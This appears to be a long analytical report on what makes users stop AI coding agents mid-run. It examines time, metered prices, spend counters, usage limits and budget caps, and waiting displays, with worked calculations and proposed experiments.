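Let h(t, s, x) be the chance that a user interrupts within the next minute, given that the run has lasted t minutes, has cost s, and is in state x. The state includes the task, the work done so far and any mistakes visible on the screen. If errors explain everything, then t and s make no difference once x is fixed:

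h(t₁, s₁, x) = h(t₂, s₂, x)

for any two times and any two amounts spent. If users also stop because of money, h rises with s while x and t stay the same. If they stop because of delay, h rises with t while x and s stay the same.

Ordinary logs can't separate the effects of time, spending and errors on interruptions, because all three tend to increase together during a run. Longer turns also give users more time in which to interrupt. Baumann and colleagues found that prompts asking for code led to turns averaging 6.3 minutes, against 3.5 for prompts about understanding or testing code, and that users interrupted the code-writing turns more often. If users had a constant 1 per cent chance of interrupting in each minute, turns of those lengths would have interruption rates of about 6.1 and 3.5 per cent, with no difference in users' patience. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that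 people interrupt more on complex tasks.

Researchers need something that changes the price or speed without changing the run. A temporary slowdown at the provider nearly does this. The agent takes the same steps and uses the same number of tokens, but each step takes longer, so t rises while s and x do not. Researchers should count stops per minute, because a run that takes twice as long gives users twice as many minutes in which to notice a mistake. New mistakes appear less often per minute when the agent is slow, so users who respond only to errors should stop no more often per minute than usual, and perhaps less often. A higher rate per minute would suggest that the delay itself matters.

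One weakness of this test is that users may take slowness as a sign that something has broken, as the developer with the slow tests did. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying slowdowns the provider has announced, since a user who knows the whole service is slow has less reason to suspect a particular run.

A faster paid mode would make a messier experiment than a slowdown. Anthropic mentions a Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. Users choose it themselves, probably when they are in a hurry, and they pay for it, so the price changes along with the speed. It also speeds up only the model's output, not other steps such as a ten-minute build.

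Resets of usage limits can help researchers isolate the effect of the quota. A subscriber with 5 per cent of an allowance left at 1.55 may have all of it back at 2.00, while the quality of the current run stays the same. If the same people interrupt less just after a reset than just before it, errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers would have to compare only runs that began before the reset, since some users will save their largest jobs until afterwards. Changes in billing allow a similar comparison for price.

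No published study appears to have used a slowdown, a faster mode or a limit reset to examine interruptions. The closest precedent is in Anthropic's August appendix. Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from a period that included the release of a new model, so that METR could compare use before and after. METR is studying how much time agents save, not when people stop them, and a new model would be a poor way to separate the effects of speed and errors because it changes both. But the same before-and-after comparison would work for a slowdown. Anthropic's tool can calculate some quantities without asking Claude to judge anything, and it could presumably calculate the number of minutes before an interruption this way.

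The public logs are probably too small for this. If prompts divide between agents in the same way as sessions, the dataset contains about 7,000 interrupted Claude Code turns. If 17 per cent of those were interrupted over slowness or excess, the share Anthropic reported, that would be about 1,200 turns, or five a day. A slowdown lasting an afternoon would include one or two. Microsoft's records of Copilot use would be large enough, since they cover 95 million turns in a single week and show which ones the user cancelled.

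Simulated users can't yet show how often people interrupt an agent because it is slow or expensive. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a program that replays recorded sessions with a different agent and writes the replies that the original user might have given. It works from a list of what the user wanted and what led them to raise or drop each request. This would be a good way to vary the agent while holding the user and the task constant. But the simulated user speaks only after the agent has finished a turn, and gives up on a request when several turns pass without progress. It can't interrupt a turn, however long or expensive the turn is.

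## What visible prices and spend counters do to stopping

Under metered billing, a user pays for each extra minute an agent works, and a live counter makes that cost hard to ignore. The user might therefore stop a run that they would have let finish on a flat monthly fee, where extra minutes add nothing to the bill.

A run is worth finishing only if p·V, the chance of success times the value of the result, exceeds the remaining cost. To see what a price adds, suppose the run has t minutes left, each costing the user w in attention and m in money. Continuing is then worthwhile if

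p·V > (w + m)·t.

A flat fee makes m zero, so charging by the minute instead changes the decision only when p·V lies between w·t and (w + m)·t. Requests in the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed cost an average of about 23 cents a minute at list prices. If a user is watching the agent, values a minute at $1 (a wage of $60 an hour) and has ten minutes left to wait, the run is worth finishing when p·V is above $10 under a flat fee and above about $12.30 on a meter, a small difference. For a user who is doing something else, w is close to zero, so the charge is almost all they lose by letting the agent continue. The price should therefore matter most to people who have left the agent alone, who are also the least likely to be there to stop it.

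The sums are usually modest. Anthropic says Claude Code costs business customers an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and that 90 per cent of users stay below $30 a day. At $60 an hour, $13 pays for 13 minutes of a developer's time. A developer who cut that bill by a tenth by stopping runs early would save $1.30 a day, but little more than a minute spent watching the counter would cancel the saving.

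### When a metered minute really costs something

Most metered plans include an allowance, which complicates the price. If F is the monthly fee, A the included usage and q the month's usage at list prices, the bill is

F + max(0, q − A).

The next dollar of usage adds nothing to the bill until the month's usage reaches the allowance, and a full dollar after that. A user who thinks ahead should therefore treat it as costing a dollar multiplied by the chance of exceeding the allowance before the month ends, which is 30 cents if that chance is 30 per cent.

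GitHub Copilot has worked roughly like this since 1 June 2026. GitHub (2026) announced that the $10 Pro plan would come with $10 of credits and the $39 Pro+ plan with $39. By late August, extra allotments had raised the credits to $15 and $70, according to *GitHub Copilot* by ChangeRadar, which tracks software prices. When the new billing went live, GitHub (2026) explained that users have to set a spending budget before they can go beyond their credits. Users who set no budget aren't charged extra, but a wasteful run early in the month leaves them with fewer credits for later.

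A price can also affect users only if they know about it. In June 2025 the code editor Cursor changed its $20 plan from a limit of 500 requests a month to an allowance based on the computing used. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the hardest requests cost an order of magnitude more than others. Cursor (2025) later apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds to anyone it had unexpectedly charged between 16 June and 4 July. During those weeks some customers paid for extra work without realising it, so the charge can't have been their reason for stopping an agent.

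A counter solves this problem only if it shows the right quantity. Token counts are a poor guide to money because different kinds of token have such different prices. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on programming tasks 2,700 times, and its output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51.1 per cent of the cost. Dollar counters can also mislead. In earlier versions of Claude Code, the cost figure kept adding up until the user closed the program, so a large number might have covered several unrelated tasks. It now returns to zero when the user clears the conversation.

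A counter also shows what the user has already spent, which the inequality above leaves out. Some users will see $4 on the screen and stop. Others may see it and feel they have spent too much to give up now, which would make them less likely to stop.

### Cheaper ways to respond than stopping

A user who sees a price can decline to start a run, choose a cheaper model or setting, or stop a run midway. Only stopping midway is an interruption, and most of the available evidence is about the other two choices.

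*My productivity is boosted, but ...* (2025) analyses user reviews of coding assistants and finds that price clearly affects whether people adopt or abandon them. One reviewer called an assistant "cool to try out but too expensive now" and gave it up. Copilot's change produced similar reactions. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, describes developers reporting bills 10 to 50 times higher than before, and one who used 54 per cent of a month's credits on a single request. People with shocking bills are more likely to post about them, so these cases don't show what happened to a typical user. But they are plausible, because the most expensive 1 per cent of requests in the logs of Zhu and colleagues cost more than $9 each, nearly the whole monthly allowance that GitHub first announced for the $10 plan.

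GitHub's *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing* offered subscribers an estimate of their costs under the new system before they had to pay them. In *GitHub Copilot's metered billing*, the developer Struyf reports a preview of about €600 extra per month, for a period that included a holiday, and still thinks the change is a good one. A preview like this gives users a reason to change their habits or leave, but it doesn't help them decide whether to stop the current run.

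Switching models can save far more than stopping. TechSpot describes a developer who connected the Chinese model DeepSeek to the same editor and estimated the cost at 7 cents for 15 million tokens. At the GPT-5.5 prices that Zhu and colleagues used, 15 million input tokens would cost $7.50 even if all of them were cached. GitHub itself added an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1 July and marketed it as "a lower-cost option", as the newsletter aidatumpoint notes in *The Token Meter Is Moving Pricing Power To Whichever Model Is Cheapest*.

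Users can sometimes save money without changing models. In Smékal's experiment, the average run cost about 12 cents with the model's thinking effort set to low and 56 cents with it set to the maximum. Turning the effort down would have saved almost four-fifths of the cost, and the low setting still usually solved four of the five tasks, which had success rates of 98 per cent or more across all the settings. Stopping a maximum-effort run halfway would probably have saved less and left the task unfinished.

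*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, finds that overall demand responds little to price, though this varies by group. Businesses pay high prices for important work, while hobbyists and automated developer tools favor cheap models. The study measures which models people use and how much, so a customer who stops half of all runs midway could look the same in its data as one who starts fewer runs.

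### No study isolates stopping midway

No published study appears to have measured whether a price or a spend counter makes users stop agents mid-turn. The closest is *Tokalator* (2026), which describes a toolkit that shows developers their coding assistant's token use. In a survey of 50 people, 82 per cent named the preview of the next turn's cost as their most valued feature. The paper concludes that the main barrier to efficient use is a lack of real-time feedback, but a survey of preferences can't show how people would act on that feedback. The preview also appears before the turn begins, so users can avoid the cost without interrupting the agent.

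Several changes in billing ought to provide better evidence. Besides Cursor, the code editor Zed moved from prompt limits to token prices, arguing that prompt limits "obscure the cost". Copilot's history is the most useful for studying interruptions. According to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), Copilot began charging for "premium requests" in mid-2025, each of which covered all the agent's work on a prompt. Token billing priced that work separately for the first time.

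The switch also created a possible comparison group. Monthly subscribers moved to token billing automatically on 1 June, while annual subscribers kept paying by the request until their plans expired. GitHub made some models count for more requests on the annual plans, which might discourage people from starting a run but shouldn't affect stopping, because a request already sent costs the same whether or not the user stops it. If monthly subscribers began to interrupt more often in June and annual subscribers didn't, the new pricing would be a plausible cause.

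The Copilot records that Liu and colleagues studied can't provide this comparison, because they cover only the first week of the new billing. There is no earlier week to compare it with, and most users would still have had nearly all their monthly credits. A week in April and another in late June would be more informative. (May is less suitable. Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, dates the announcement to 27 April, and GitHub planned to offer bill previews from early May, so users may have started to adjust before they paid anything.)

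Even a good comparison of this kind could mislead, because a price also changes which runs people start. Suppose users on a flat fee start 800 useful runs and stop 3 per cent of them, and start another 200 on a whim and stop 12 per cent of those. They stop 48 of 1,000 runs, or 4.8 per cent. Now suppose a price deters all the runs started on a whim and raises the stopping rate for useful runs to 4 per cent. The overall rate falls to 4 per cent, even though users have become more willing to stop useful runs. A move to cheaper models could instead raise the overall rate, if those models make more mistakes that people need to correct.

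An experiment could avoid both problems by changing the price only after the run has begun. Every user would see the same price and choose a model. A random half would then get a discount on the remaining work, and the other half would get a neutral message, so that both groups looked at the screen equally often. Because the runs would be alike at that point, any later difference in stopping would come from the price. Researchers could test a spend counter the same way, by showing it to a random half of users after the run has begun.

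### When the employer pays

Many developers use agents at their employer's expense, so a higher price affects them only if the employer puts pressure on them to spend less. Employers are paying attention to the expense. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a survey in which 98 per cent of specialists in managing cloud costs said they now manage spending on AI. It also describes a GitHub dashboard that relates Copilot credits to cost per developer, share of payroll and the number of pull requests per month. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. Anthropic's upper figure of $250 a month comes to $3,000 a year, so spending would have to grow many times over for the forecast to come true.

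Monthly figures like these give a developer a reason to reduce total spending, which they can do without ever interrupting an agent. The warnings may also go to someone other than the developer. When GitHub introduced budgets for individual employees in June, it said administrators would get an email as a user approached the budget. The administrator doesn't know whether the run in progress is worth finishing.

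Budgets may also be too generous to affect most people. Enterprise DNA reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited employees to $1,500 a month per tool. That is six to ten times the average monthly cost that Anthropic gives for Claude Code. A developer with average usage could ignore such a limit, but a heavy user running several agents at once could not. How a price affects someone below a hard ceiling is a separate question from what happens when they reach it.

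Some employers have created the opposite incentive. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) mentions reports of companies with internal leaderboards for token use, and of programmers who give agents pointless tasks to increase their own spending. For these programmers, m is effectively negative because each extra minute of agent work improves their standing. A spend counter would give them a reason to let a bad run continue.

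### How badly people and models foresee the cost

A user who sees $3 on a counter can't tell whether the run is expensive without some idea of what it should cost. The agent's own forecast is not much help. The best correlation Bai and colleagues found between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between tasks in a simple linear fit. For input tokens, which made up most of the cost, the best figure was 0.38, from Kimi K2. Forecasts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while those by GPT-5.2 cost less than 6 per cent of the task's cost.

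The forecasts were also too low, so if a coding agent displayed one beside the running total, ordinary runs would regularly exceed it. Users might take this as a sign of trouble, and a bad forecast could then cause more unnecessary stops than no forecast.

How large an overrun should worry a user depends on how much cost varies between identical attempts. Bai and colleagues report a 30-fold difference between runs of the same task, but only in their abstract and introduction, which don't identify the runs or make clear whether the same model produced both. In their detailed results, when a model attempted the same problem four times, its most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest. The figures are compatible because the twofold difference is an average over hundreds of problems for each model, while the 30-fold difference is the most extreme case in the whole dataset.

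Smékal's results support the smaller figure as a guide to ordinary runs. Repeats of an identical prompt typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two-thirds of them cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and the typical amount multiplied by 1.34. If costs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues found. A gap of 30 times would almost never occur under the same assumption, so it probably involves a run in which the agent gave up at once or got badly stuck. A run that costs 1.5 times as much as the last attempt is therefore not unusual, but one that costs ten times as much is worth checking.

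The user's own wording can also raise the cost of a run. Smékal wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each of five tasks and ran each version 15 times at three levels of thinking effort. Replacing a full specification with a short description of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7 per cent on average, with a 90 per cent credible interval from 5.1 to 58.7 per cent. The increase was 13 per cent on one task and 115 per cent on another. None of the cuts measurably changed the success rate, so a user who gave a vague request and then saw the counter climb could easily think the run was failing when the short request had raised the cost. A fixed limit can also stop runs that would have succeeded. Smékal's first limit on the length of runs mostly cut off those with sparse instructions, and 108 of the 112 affected runs completed successfully when the limit was doubled.

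Other influences are harder for a user to guess. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* finds that agents use significantly more tokens in less common programming languages than in Python, with comparable success rates. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) finds that impolite prompts lead to longer answers than polite ones do, and estimates that this could be worth up to $11 million a month to OpenAI. It also notes that customers control the length of their prompts but have little control over the length of the replies.

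Running a task once is a much better guide to its cost than asking for a forecast. Smékal used four tasks to learn which combinations of instructions and thinking effort were relatively expensive, then predicted costs for the fifth. Without running the fifth task, the typical error was 161 per cent. One run at low effort, costing 11 cents, cut it to 36 per cent. Even then, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the average cost of nine in ten combinations. The method suits a company that repeats similar jobs every day, but is less useful to someone with a single bug to fix, because the trial run will often fix it.

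### Analogies from electricity, phones and internet access

Economists have studied meters and usage alerts for longer in other markets. The three studies below are analogies, because none involved AI agents.

The closest thing to a spend counter is the home electricity display that Katrina Jessoe and David Rapson tested in a randomised trial published in 2014. Some households in Connecticut faced temporary price rises, and others faced the same rises but also had a display showing their electricity use in real time. The price rises alone reduced consumption by 0 to 7 per cent, compared with 8 to 22 per cent when households also had the display. Jessoe and Rapson attribute the difference to households learning how much electricity their appliances used, rather than to the display simply reminding them of the price.

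Such learning would be harder with agents, because the same request can cost twice as much the next time. A household can also turn an air conditioner down a little and still get some cooling, whereas half a bug fix may be worth nothing. The trial measured total consumption, so its results don't show whether people switched something off or never switched it on. The same question applies to spend counters, which could lead people to stop an agent or never start one.

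Phone contracts once had the same structure as Copilot's plans, with a fee, an allowance and a charge for anything above it. Michael Grubb and Matthew Osborne used customers' bills to study an American agreement that required phone companies to alert customers who exceeded their allowance. They found that people paid little attention to their usage so far, so an alert would give them new information. But their statistical model, published in 2015, predicted that the alerts would leave the average customer $33 a year worse off, because phone companies would respond by raising their fixed fees. That figure is a prediction, not an observed effect. The study also provides little evidence about ending a call halfway. Unlike a user waiting for an agent, someone on the phone knows roughly what another minute will bring and can finish the conversation politely.

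Anja Lambrecht and Bernd Skiera's 2006 study of internet customers suggests that meters bother people for reasons other than money. Many customers chose a flat rate even though paying by use would have cost them less. One cause was the taxi-meter effect, in which people enjoy a service less when they are aware of the cost rising as they use it. If agent users feel the same, a counter might lead them to stop runs that are well worth the price. But Lambrecht and Skiera studied which tariff people chose, not when they logged off, and much of what those customers did online was presumably for pleasure. A developer whose employer pays for the tokens may not mind the meter.

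## What usage limits and budget caps do to stopping

A subscription with a flat monthly fee doesn't charge for each extra minute of an agent's work, but it limits usage. Reaching the limit can end a run. The user also has a reason to stop a run before then, because the quota it uses won't be available for anything else.

### What happens to a run at the ceiling

Most paid Claude plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and Anthropic counts ordinary chat and Claude Code towards both. According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, Plus subscribers have five-hour and weekly Codex allowances, the more expensive Pro plans have only a weekly one, and the cheaper Go plan has a monthly one. Users and employers can also set their own caps. The table gives the current rules from OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, Docker's *Budget* (which covers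 Docker's own agent program), and Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation.

| Ceiling | Effect on a run in progress | How work can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude five-hour or weekly limit | Claude Code can send no more requests, so the run stops | Wait for the reset or pay for extra usage |
| Codex usage limit | The current turn can continue, within fair-use limits | Wait, buy credits, use a saved reset or upgrade |
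| Monthly spend limit on a Claude account | The run stops once neither the plan nor paid credits can cover it | Raise the limit or wait for the plan's allowance to reset |
| Copilot session limit | The current response finishes, then the run pauses | Raise the limit |
| Dollar cap on an unattended Claude Code run | The run stops once its estimated cost reaches the cap | Resume the conversation with a new budget |
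| Docker budget for money, tokens or working time | The run stops after the current round | Edit the configuration |

The difference between Claude Code and Codex matters most to someone who is almost out of quota. A turn contains many requests, so a Claude Code user who starts a long job with 2 per cent left may end up with half the files changed. In Codex, a long job may be the best use of the last 2 per cent, because the agent can finish the turn. A Codex user who interrupts after passing the limit loses that extra work and has no quota left for a new turn, so it may be better to let the agent finish despite a small mistake.

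An agent keeps running after a usage warning. Claude Code can show users that they have used, say, 85 per cent of their five-hour allowance, and Docker's gauge turns amber well before a limit and red just short of it. A user who stops the agent after seeing such a warning has made an economic stop. If the provider blocks the next request instead, the run ends without a decision by the user.

Users can end a run that is still going because a leftover usage warning makes them think it has stopped. Claude subscribers can turn on usage credits, which let them continue at metered prices after their allowance runs out. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* cautions that the old warning may still be on the screen when the switch to credits happens, which can make it look as if the work has stopped, and a user may then close the session.

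### Which runs a ceiling ends

A usage limit stops whichever run is in progress when the user reaches it, however well the agent is doing, so it is more likely to stop runs that use more tokens. Suppose 30 per cent of runs fail, and failing runs use 1.5 times as many tokens as successful ones. Failing runs then use 0.45/(0.45 + 0.70), or 39 per cent, of all tokens. If the user reaches the limit at a random point in their token use, about 39 per cent of the runs it stops would have failed anyway. That is better than the 30 per cent expected from stopping runs at random, but most of the stopped runs would still have succeeded.

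When several agents share a spending limit, one that is stuck in a loop can use it up and stop others that are making good progress. Docker still makes agents assigned to the same budget draw on a single total, because otherwise a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents.

### Why people might ration, and when they should stop rationing

Suppose a subscriber has 20 per cent of a weekly allowance left for two days, and a run will use 8 per cent. The run costs no extra money, but it takes two-fifths of the remaining allowance, leaving 6 per cent a day instead of 10. The subscriber might stop the run for that reason alone.

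Whether stopping makes sense depends on what else the subscriber would do with the quota. Let λ be the value of the later work that one percentage point would support, and q the number of points the run still needs. With w for the value of a minute of the user's attention and t for the minutes left, continuing is worthwhile if

p·V > w·t + λ·q.

If the subscriber's other plans need only 10 points, the allowance covers both those plans and the run, so λ is zero. If the subscriber could fill all 20 points with other work worth $3 a point, the 8-point run displaces $24 of that work. Halfway through the run, only the remaining 4 points count, so the cost of continuing falls to $12.

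When users can buy more usage, λ has an upper limit, because nobody needs to give up work worth more than the price of replacing the quota. That price may still be high. The developer who blogs as LinuxJedi points out that a Claude subscription's allowance is typically worth much more than the subscription fee, whereas usage credits cost the standard metered rates. The length of the window also matters, because running out of a five-hour allowance delays work by a few hours at most, while running out of a weekly one on the second day can delay it by most of a week.

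The incentive reverses just before a reset, because unused quota is about to expire and λ falls to zero. A user with 20 per cent left and an hour to go can let a doubtful run continue, or start one that would not normally be worth the quota, since they give up only their attention.

This holds only if every relevant limit is about to reset. Claude Code counts the same usage against both the five-hour and weekly allowances, so a user with quota to spare in the five-hour window may still have little left for the week. Anthropic warns that a burst of heavy use, such as many agents working in parallel, can exhaust the weekly allowance before the five-hour window ends.

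Codex users also have to guess when the next reset will come, because OpenAI sometimes restores allowances as a promotion, with no fixed schedule. A reset brings the allowance back to 100 per cent whatever is left, so a user who has saved half a week's quota gains nothing from having saved it. OpenAI also grants "banked" resets, which users can redeem when they choose until they expire. Users can redeem one only if at least one of the allowances it covers is below 80 per cent, so a user with 90 per cent left and a reset about to expire has a reason to use more than 10 percentage points first.

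A user who thinks ahead should do all this, but it is unknown whether real users do. Providers encourage people to ration in other ways. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* suggests planning intensive work around the five-hour windows, and OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* suggests switching to a smaller model when a limit is near. Switching early stretches the remaining quota, but switching after a Claude subscriber has hit the five-hour or weekly limit usually doesn't help, because all the models share those limits.

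### A research project that hit its spend limit

Providers don't appear to publish how often limits end runs, but one research team counted how many runs finished in its own project. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used Claude Code to produce a mathematical survey of about 400 pages and an accompanying website. A single supervising Claude session directed the work and launched 422 agent runs, of which 358 finished.

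At 20:52 on 1 October 2026, the account reached a spend limit and 29 runs failed. Twelve were partway through their work, and the other 17 failed within seconds of starting. Nothing suggests that these runs were going badly. They happened to be running or starting when the account reached its limit.

The supervising session checked the logs, launched new agents for the unfinished jobs and told each one to read and finish the partial file its predecessor had left. Four of the files were programs for the website's interactive figures.

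The partial files could have saved the new agents from redoing up to about 1.7 million tokens of work, or 1.4 per cent of the total for all the runs. This rough estimate assumes that the 12 interrupted runs were halfway through on average, and that a full run used the project's average of about 277,000 fresh tokens, counting text written to the cache and text the model generated. The new agents still had to read the files and write the rest, and anything their predecessors had worked out but not written down was lost.

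Saved files help only if the system can also identify which jobs are finished. Li and colleagues report that a first attempt to resume, which lasted less than two minutes, restarted some completed jobs because the tool reuses saved results only up to the first call that has changed.

Some of the interrupted work never resumed. Six of the failed runs were supposed to check mathematical results for a second time, with two agents assigned to each result. One result therefore got no second-round report, and four got one instead of two. Editors made up for the missing reports in a later review, but the planned independent checks didn't take place. A calculation based on tokens doesn't include this loss, which could matter more than the money if a mistake survived.

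When a spend limit stops an agent, work it hasn't saved to a file can become inaccessible. In an anecdote from the software company Kurrent, an employee's organisation hit its monthly limit when a Claude Code job was about 80 per cent done. The employee says there was no warning, and that the agent had already worked out the remaining 20 per cent in its reasoning, but the session could not continue.

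### What users do next

Waiting for a usage limit to reset has become easier. Claude Code can keep a session open and continue the interrupted task shortly after the reset. In August, Anthropic (2026) added a similar option to its desktop app, which makes the five-hour limit more like a pause than a stop for users who choose it. The option does not apply to the weekly limit.

A long pause can still cost money, because the prompt cache expires. In Anthropic's sample usage screen, the cache lasts an hour. After that, the model has to process the whole conversation again. At GPT-5.5's list prices, for example, the first request after the pause would cost $1 instead of 10 cents for a 200,000-token history. Switching models can also add this cost, since each model has its own cache.

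Other users pay to continue, or they switch tools. In May 2026 Anthropic moved subscribers' use of outside agent programs to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the change as an opening for OpenAI to attract heavy users to Codex. It is unclear how many of them moved.

When a token limit stops an agent partway through a job, finishing the work by hand may not be practical. Di Chiappari (2026), in *What to do when tokens run out*, retells an online anecdote about a consultant who used up a day's tokens, asked for more, was refused, and claimed to have nothing else to do until the reset. Commenters said the consultant should have picked up the work midway. Di Chiappari disagrees, arguing that when several agents have been working in parallel, a person could spend hours just understanding the simplest part, and that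 after the reset the agent might delete the person's work and recreate it in seconds.

Forum users describe running out of quota, but their posts don't show how often this happens. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex - Usage after the limit reset update*, one user reported that a single prompt had twice used up the whole five-hour allowance without finishing, though the problem later seemed to have gone away. In *Codex Weekly Quota Exhausted on 20x Plan*, D_Anil_Reddy had run out through normal development work and asked about a courtesy reset. The reply suggested buying credits, using a banked reset or waiting.

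### Hard caps against warnings

Willison argues for hard caps because a bill can grow overnight while nobody is watching. Writing for OpenAI, Cohen (2026) argues against hard stops in *Beyond rate limits* because they frustrate people who are getting value from the product. OpenAI therefore built a system that switches from the included allowance to purchased credits within the same request, so that limits "disappear into the background". OpenAI earns money from those credits, and a limit that users don't notice can't prompt them to ask whether a run is still worth paying for.

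A prepaid balance limits spending because it can run out, but it offers less protection if it refills automatically. Anthropic lets subscribers turn on automatic top-ups and set their monthly spend limit to unlimited, which together bring back the risk of a surprise bill. According to Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code*, developers who sign in with an API key, and therefore pay for every token, have no usage cap. They can still run out of prepaid credit or set a cap themselves.

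The choice between a warning and a hard cap depends mainly on how quickly somebody can respond. Let R be what a runaway agent spends between the warning and the moment someone stops it, L the cost of restarting a good run after a hard stop, and q the share of runs reaching the ceiling that are runaways. A hard cap is the cheaper choice on average if

q·R > (1 − q)·L,

which means that q must be greater than L/(R + L).

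At 23 cents a minute, the average in the logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a user who responds to a warning after five minutes loses $1.15 to a runaway agent. If restarting a good run takes $10 worth of the user's time, a hard cap saves money only if more than about 90 per cent of the runs it stops are runaways. If nobody reads a midnight warning for eight hours, the loss rises to about $110 and the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. Saved state also favours hard caps. If it cuts the cost of restarting to $1, the threshold for the user who responds after five minutes falls from about 90 to 47 per cent.

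In line with this calculation, GitHub recommends Copilot's session limits especially for automated work that nobody is monitoring. The budgets that employers set for individuals are stricter and always block further use once they are spent. A budget for a cost centre (a group of employees whose spending the company tracks together) blocks use only if the employer has turned that setting on.

When someone is at the keyboard, a pause avoids much of the conflict between limiting spending and finishing the task, because it stops the spending without throwing away the run. Copilot's session limit works this way. Docker's program offers to continue when a run reaches its limit on the number of rounds, but not when it reaches its budget. Docker reasons that users set a budget deliberately, so they should have to edit the configuration to raise it. This protects people from repeatedly agreeing to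 spend one more dollar, but it also ends some runs that needed only one more dollar.

Even a hard cap may not stop an agent at the limit. LinuxJedi set a one-cent cap on a Claude Code run, which spent 8.4 cents before stopping. An extra 7 cents would hardly matter on a $5 cap, but the excess could be larger when several agents have requests under way. Time caps can fail more seriously. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, so the budget doesn't run out while the user is reading or away. But it checks the total only between rounds, so a ten-minute cap won't interrupt a hung command, and someone has to notice it and press stop.

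## What waiting and elapsed-time displays do to stopping

A hung command keeps running until somebody notices it, and by then the user may be doing something else. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people, of whom 11 said they switched to other work while an agent ran and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Ten often watched the agent, so at least nine did both at different times. They struggled to choose between watching and switching because they couldn't predict the wait. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

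The interviewees were engineers, designers and researchers, and 11 of them used agents several times a day. Pu and colleagues asked each person to go through their two or three most recent waits, which should give a more accurate picture than asking what they usually do. People who watched the agent struggled to follow its trace (its running record of its reasoning), and one said they failed to notice the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. Pu and colleagues describe only one stop from these interviews, by the user who saw the agent in the wrong folder. That stop followed an error, so it wasn't an economic stop.

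### Losing patience or leaving

People who stay at the screen may become impatient or spot a mistake, and either can lead them to press stop. People who leave can't stop anything until they come back. Let a(t) be the share of users still watching a run after t minutes, and g(t) the chance that a watching user stops it within the next minute. Users then stop runs at a rate of

a(t)·g(t)

per minute. Suppose 80 per cent are watching in the first minute and 1 per cent of those stop the run. By the tenth minute only 20 per cent are watching, but they have become impatient and 3 per cent of them stop it. The overall rate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent, although the people still watching are three times as likely to stop.

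This complicates using a provider's slowdown to test for impatience. If people switch to something else during the slowdown, stops per minute could fall even though those who stay are less patient than usual. Researchers would need to know whether the agent's window was in view.

Runs that finish also don't show how long the user would have waited. *To Wait or Not to Wait*, a 2018 study of call centres, points out the same problem with callers who get an answer. A turn that ends after 40 seconds shows only that the user was willing to wait at least 40 seconds. The average wait before an interruption therefore understates users' patience, because it leaves out everyone whose run finished first. Users who have left cause the opposite error, because they look extremely patient in a log.

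### A side chat that kept people at the screen

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. It reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and files as they appear, lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, and suggests ideas to explore next. The user can ask it questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

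Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. The median wait was similar, at 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. But participants left the agent's tab in 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar, compared with 26 of 56 without. They spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35 per cent without.

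Participants also rated each condition on seven-point scales. With Sidecar, the median rating for attention drifting away fell from 6 to 3, and the rating for making progress while the agent worked rose from 2 to 5. Mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants' ratings of how well they understood what the agent was doing rose only from 4.5 to 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

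Pu and colleagues recorded attention, prompts and workload. They did not design the test to measure stopping, and they told participants to keep the agent running, which would have discouraged stops. Participants' comments suggest effects on stopping in both directions. Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one of them said such warnings could help a user end a run early and "save tokens". In that case, an error would prompt the stop and the saving would be a second reason. But another participant, who normally held ideas back for fear of interrupting the agent, liked having somewhere to put them in the meantime.

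If people stopped runs at the same rate per minute of watching, the extra attention alone would produce more stops. The share of the wait not spent in other tabs rose from 65 to 87 per cent, or by about a third. That overstates the change in watching, because someone looking at Sidecar isn't necessarily looking at the agent. At least one participant also kept the agent's tab open while using a phone.

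### What the displays reveal

An elapsed-time display is most useful to someone who knows how long the current step should take. If a user sees that a test that usually takes 20 seconds has been running for ten minutes, they have good reason to suspect it has hung.

A progress bar shows how much of a task is done, so it needs a known total. The total is known for a file download but not for an agent run, because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the length of a wait from the prompt and other early signs. The predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the wait, so Sidecar relies on elapsed time instead. Pu and colleagues suspect that agent runs are harder to forecast than ordinary computing jobs because agents branch and backtrack.

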